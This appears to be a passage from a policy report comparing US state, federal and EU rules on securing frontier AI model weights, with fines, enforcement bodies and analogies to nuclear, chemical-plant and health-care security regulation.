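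New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law does much to require outside checks on whether a company's controls exist and work. Illinois has a law on audits, which could provide those checks. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one.

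In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

| Rule | What developers must do about weights | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Protect the model and its infrastructure adequately | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
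| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls and use an outside auditor | Nobody with legal powers | None |

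The American fines are small compared with the cost of security. A company of 3,000 needs 150 security staff at SL3. If each cost an illustrative $300,000 a year, the team would cost $45 million annually, or 45 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A company that considered only the fines would choose to pay them. Bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits after an attack would cost it far more, but these are uncertain and may come years later. The European penalty is much harder to ignore because it could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

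The federal government has focused on what models can do. Semafor's *View* column reports that the White House asks developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, under a framework it doesn't plan to publish. The assessment doesn't test how well developers guard the weights, and it comes late, because the weights exist for weeks or months before release.

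A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would turn requirements like California's and New York's into federal law. According to an early reading by the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to enforce the rules, a power to shut systems down in an emergency, and a licensing scheme for the largest developers. It would also permanently override state laws, so states could not step in if the new official chose not to act or the office was not ready. The blogger had not yet analysed the full text, and Congress could change it.

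Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser quoted by Gupta, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help by giving companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. The companies need this help so that their security teams know who is trying to get in, and they need stronger requirements because some might not otherwise pay to act on the warnings.

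### How other dangerous industries enforce security

RAND's study of security compliance compares AI with the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. In the United States, those industries differ greatly in how early the authorities get involved.

Nuclear regulators act before anything goes wrong. A power station needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which describes the attackers the station must be able to defeat. These include trained, armed people who are willing to die and have help from an insider. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests the station's guards. RAND's scales for AI also start from a description of the attacker, so a regulator could adopt this approach fairly easily. Inspectors could then check laboratories against the 262 specific controls that RAND listed in 2026.

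Chemical plants had a similar but lighter system until July 2023, when Congress let the federal programme's legal authority lapse. The programme ranked sites by risk, approved their security plans and checked staff against the government's list of suspected terrorists. AI laboratories would benefit from such a check, which a private employer can't carry out alone, although it would catch only people the government already suspected.

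In health care, regulators mostly act after a failure. Hospitals must protect patients' records and report breaches, and a regulator may then investigate and fine them. The laws in California and New York are closer to this approach than to nuclear licensing. The approach is a poor fit for model weights because fining a laboratory doesn't recover stolen weights. It may still improve security at other laboratories if they learn how the theft happened.

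A licensing system like the one for nuclear power stations would be expensive for AI developers. A power station changes little from year to year, but a laboratory constantly alters its software and trains new models, so an inspection could be out of date within weeks. Regulators could reduce the burden by licensing the systems that store the weights and leaving most research alone. They could also publish overall results while keeping the details of their tests secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't publish its full description of the attackers that power stations must defend against, but it reports to Congress each year on how the stations performed as a group. A similar report on AI laboratories would let the public see whether they were passing without revealing details that would help a thief.
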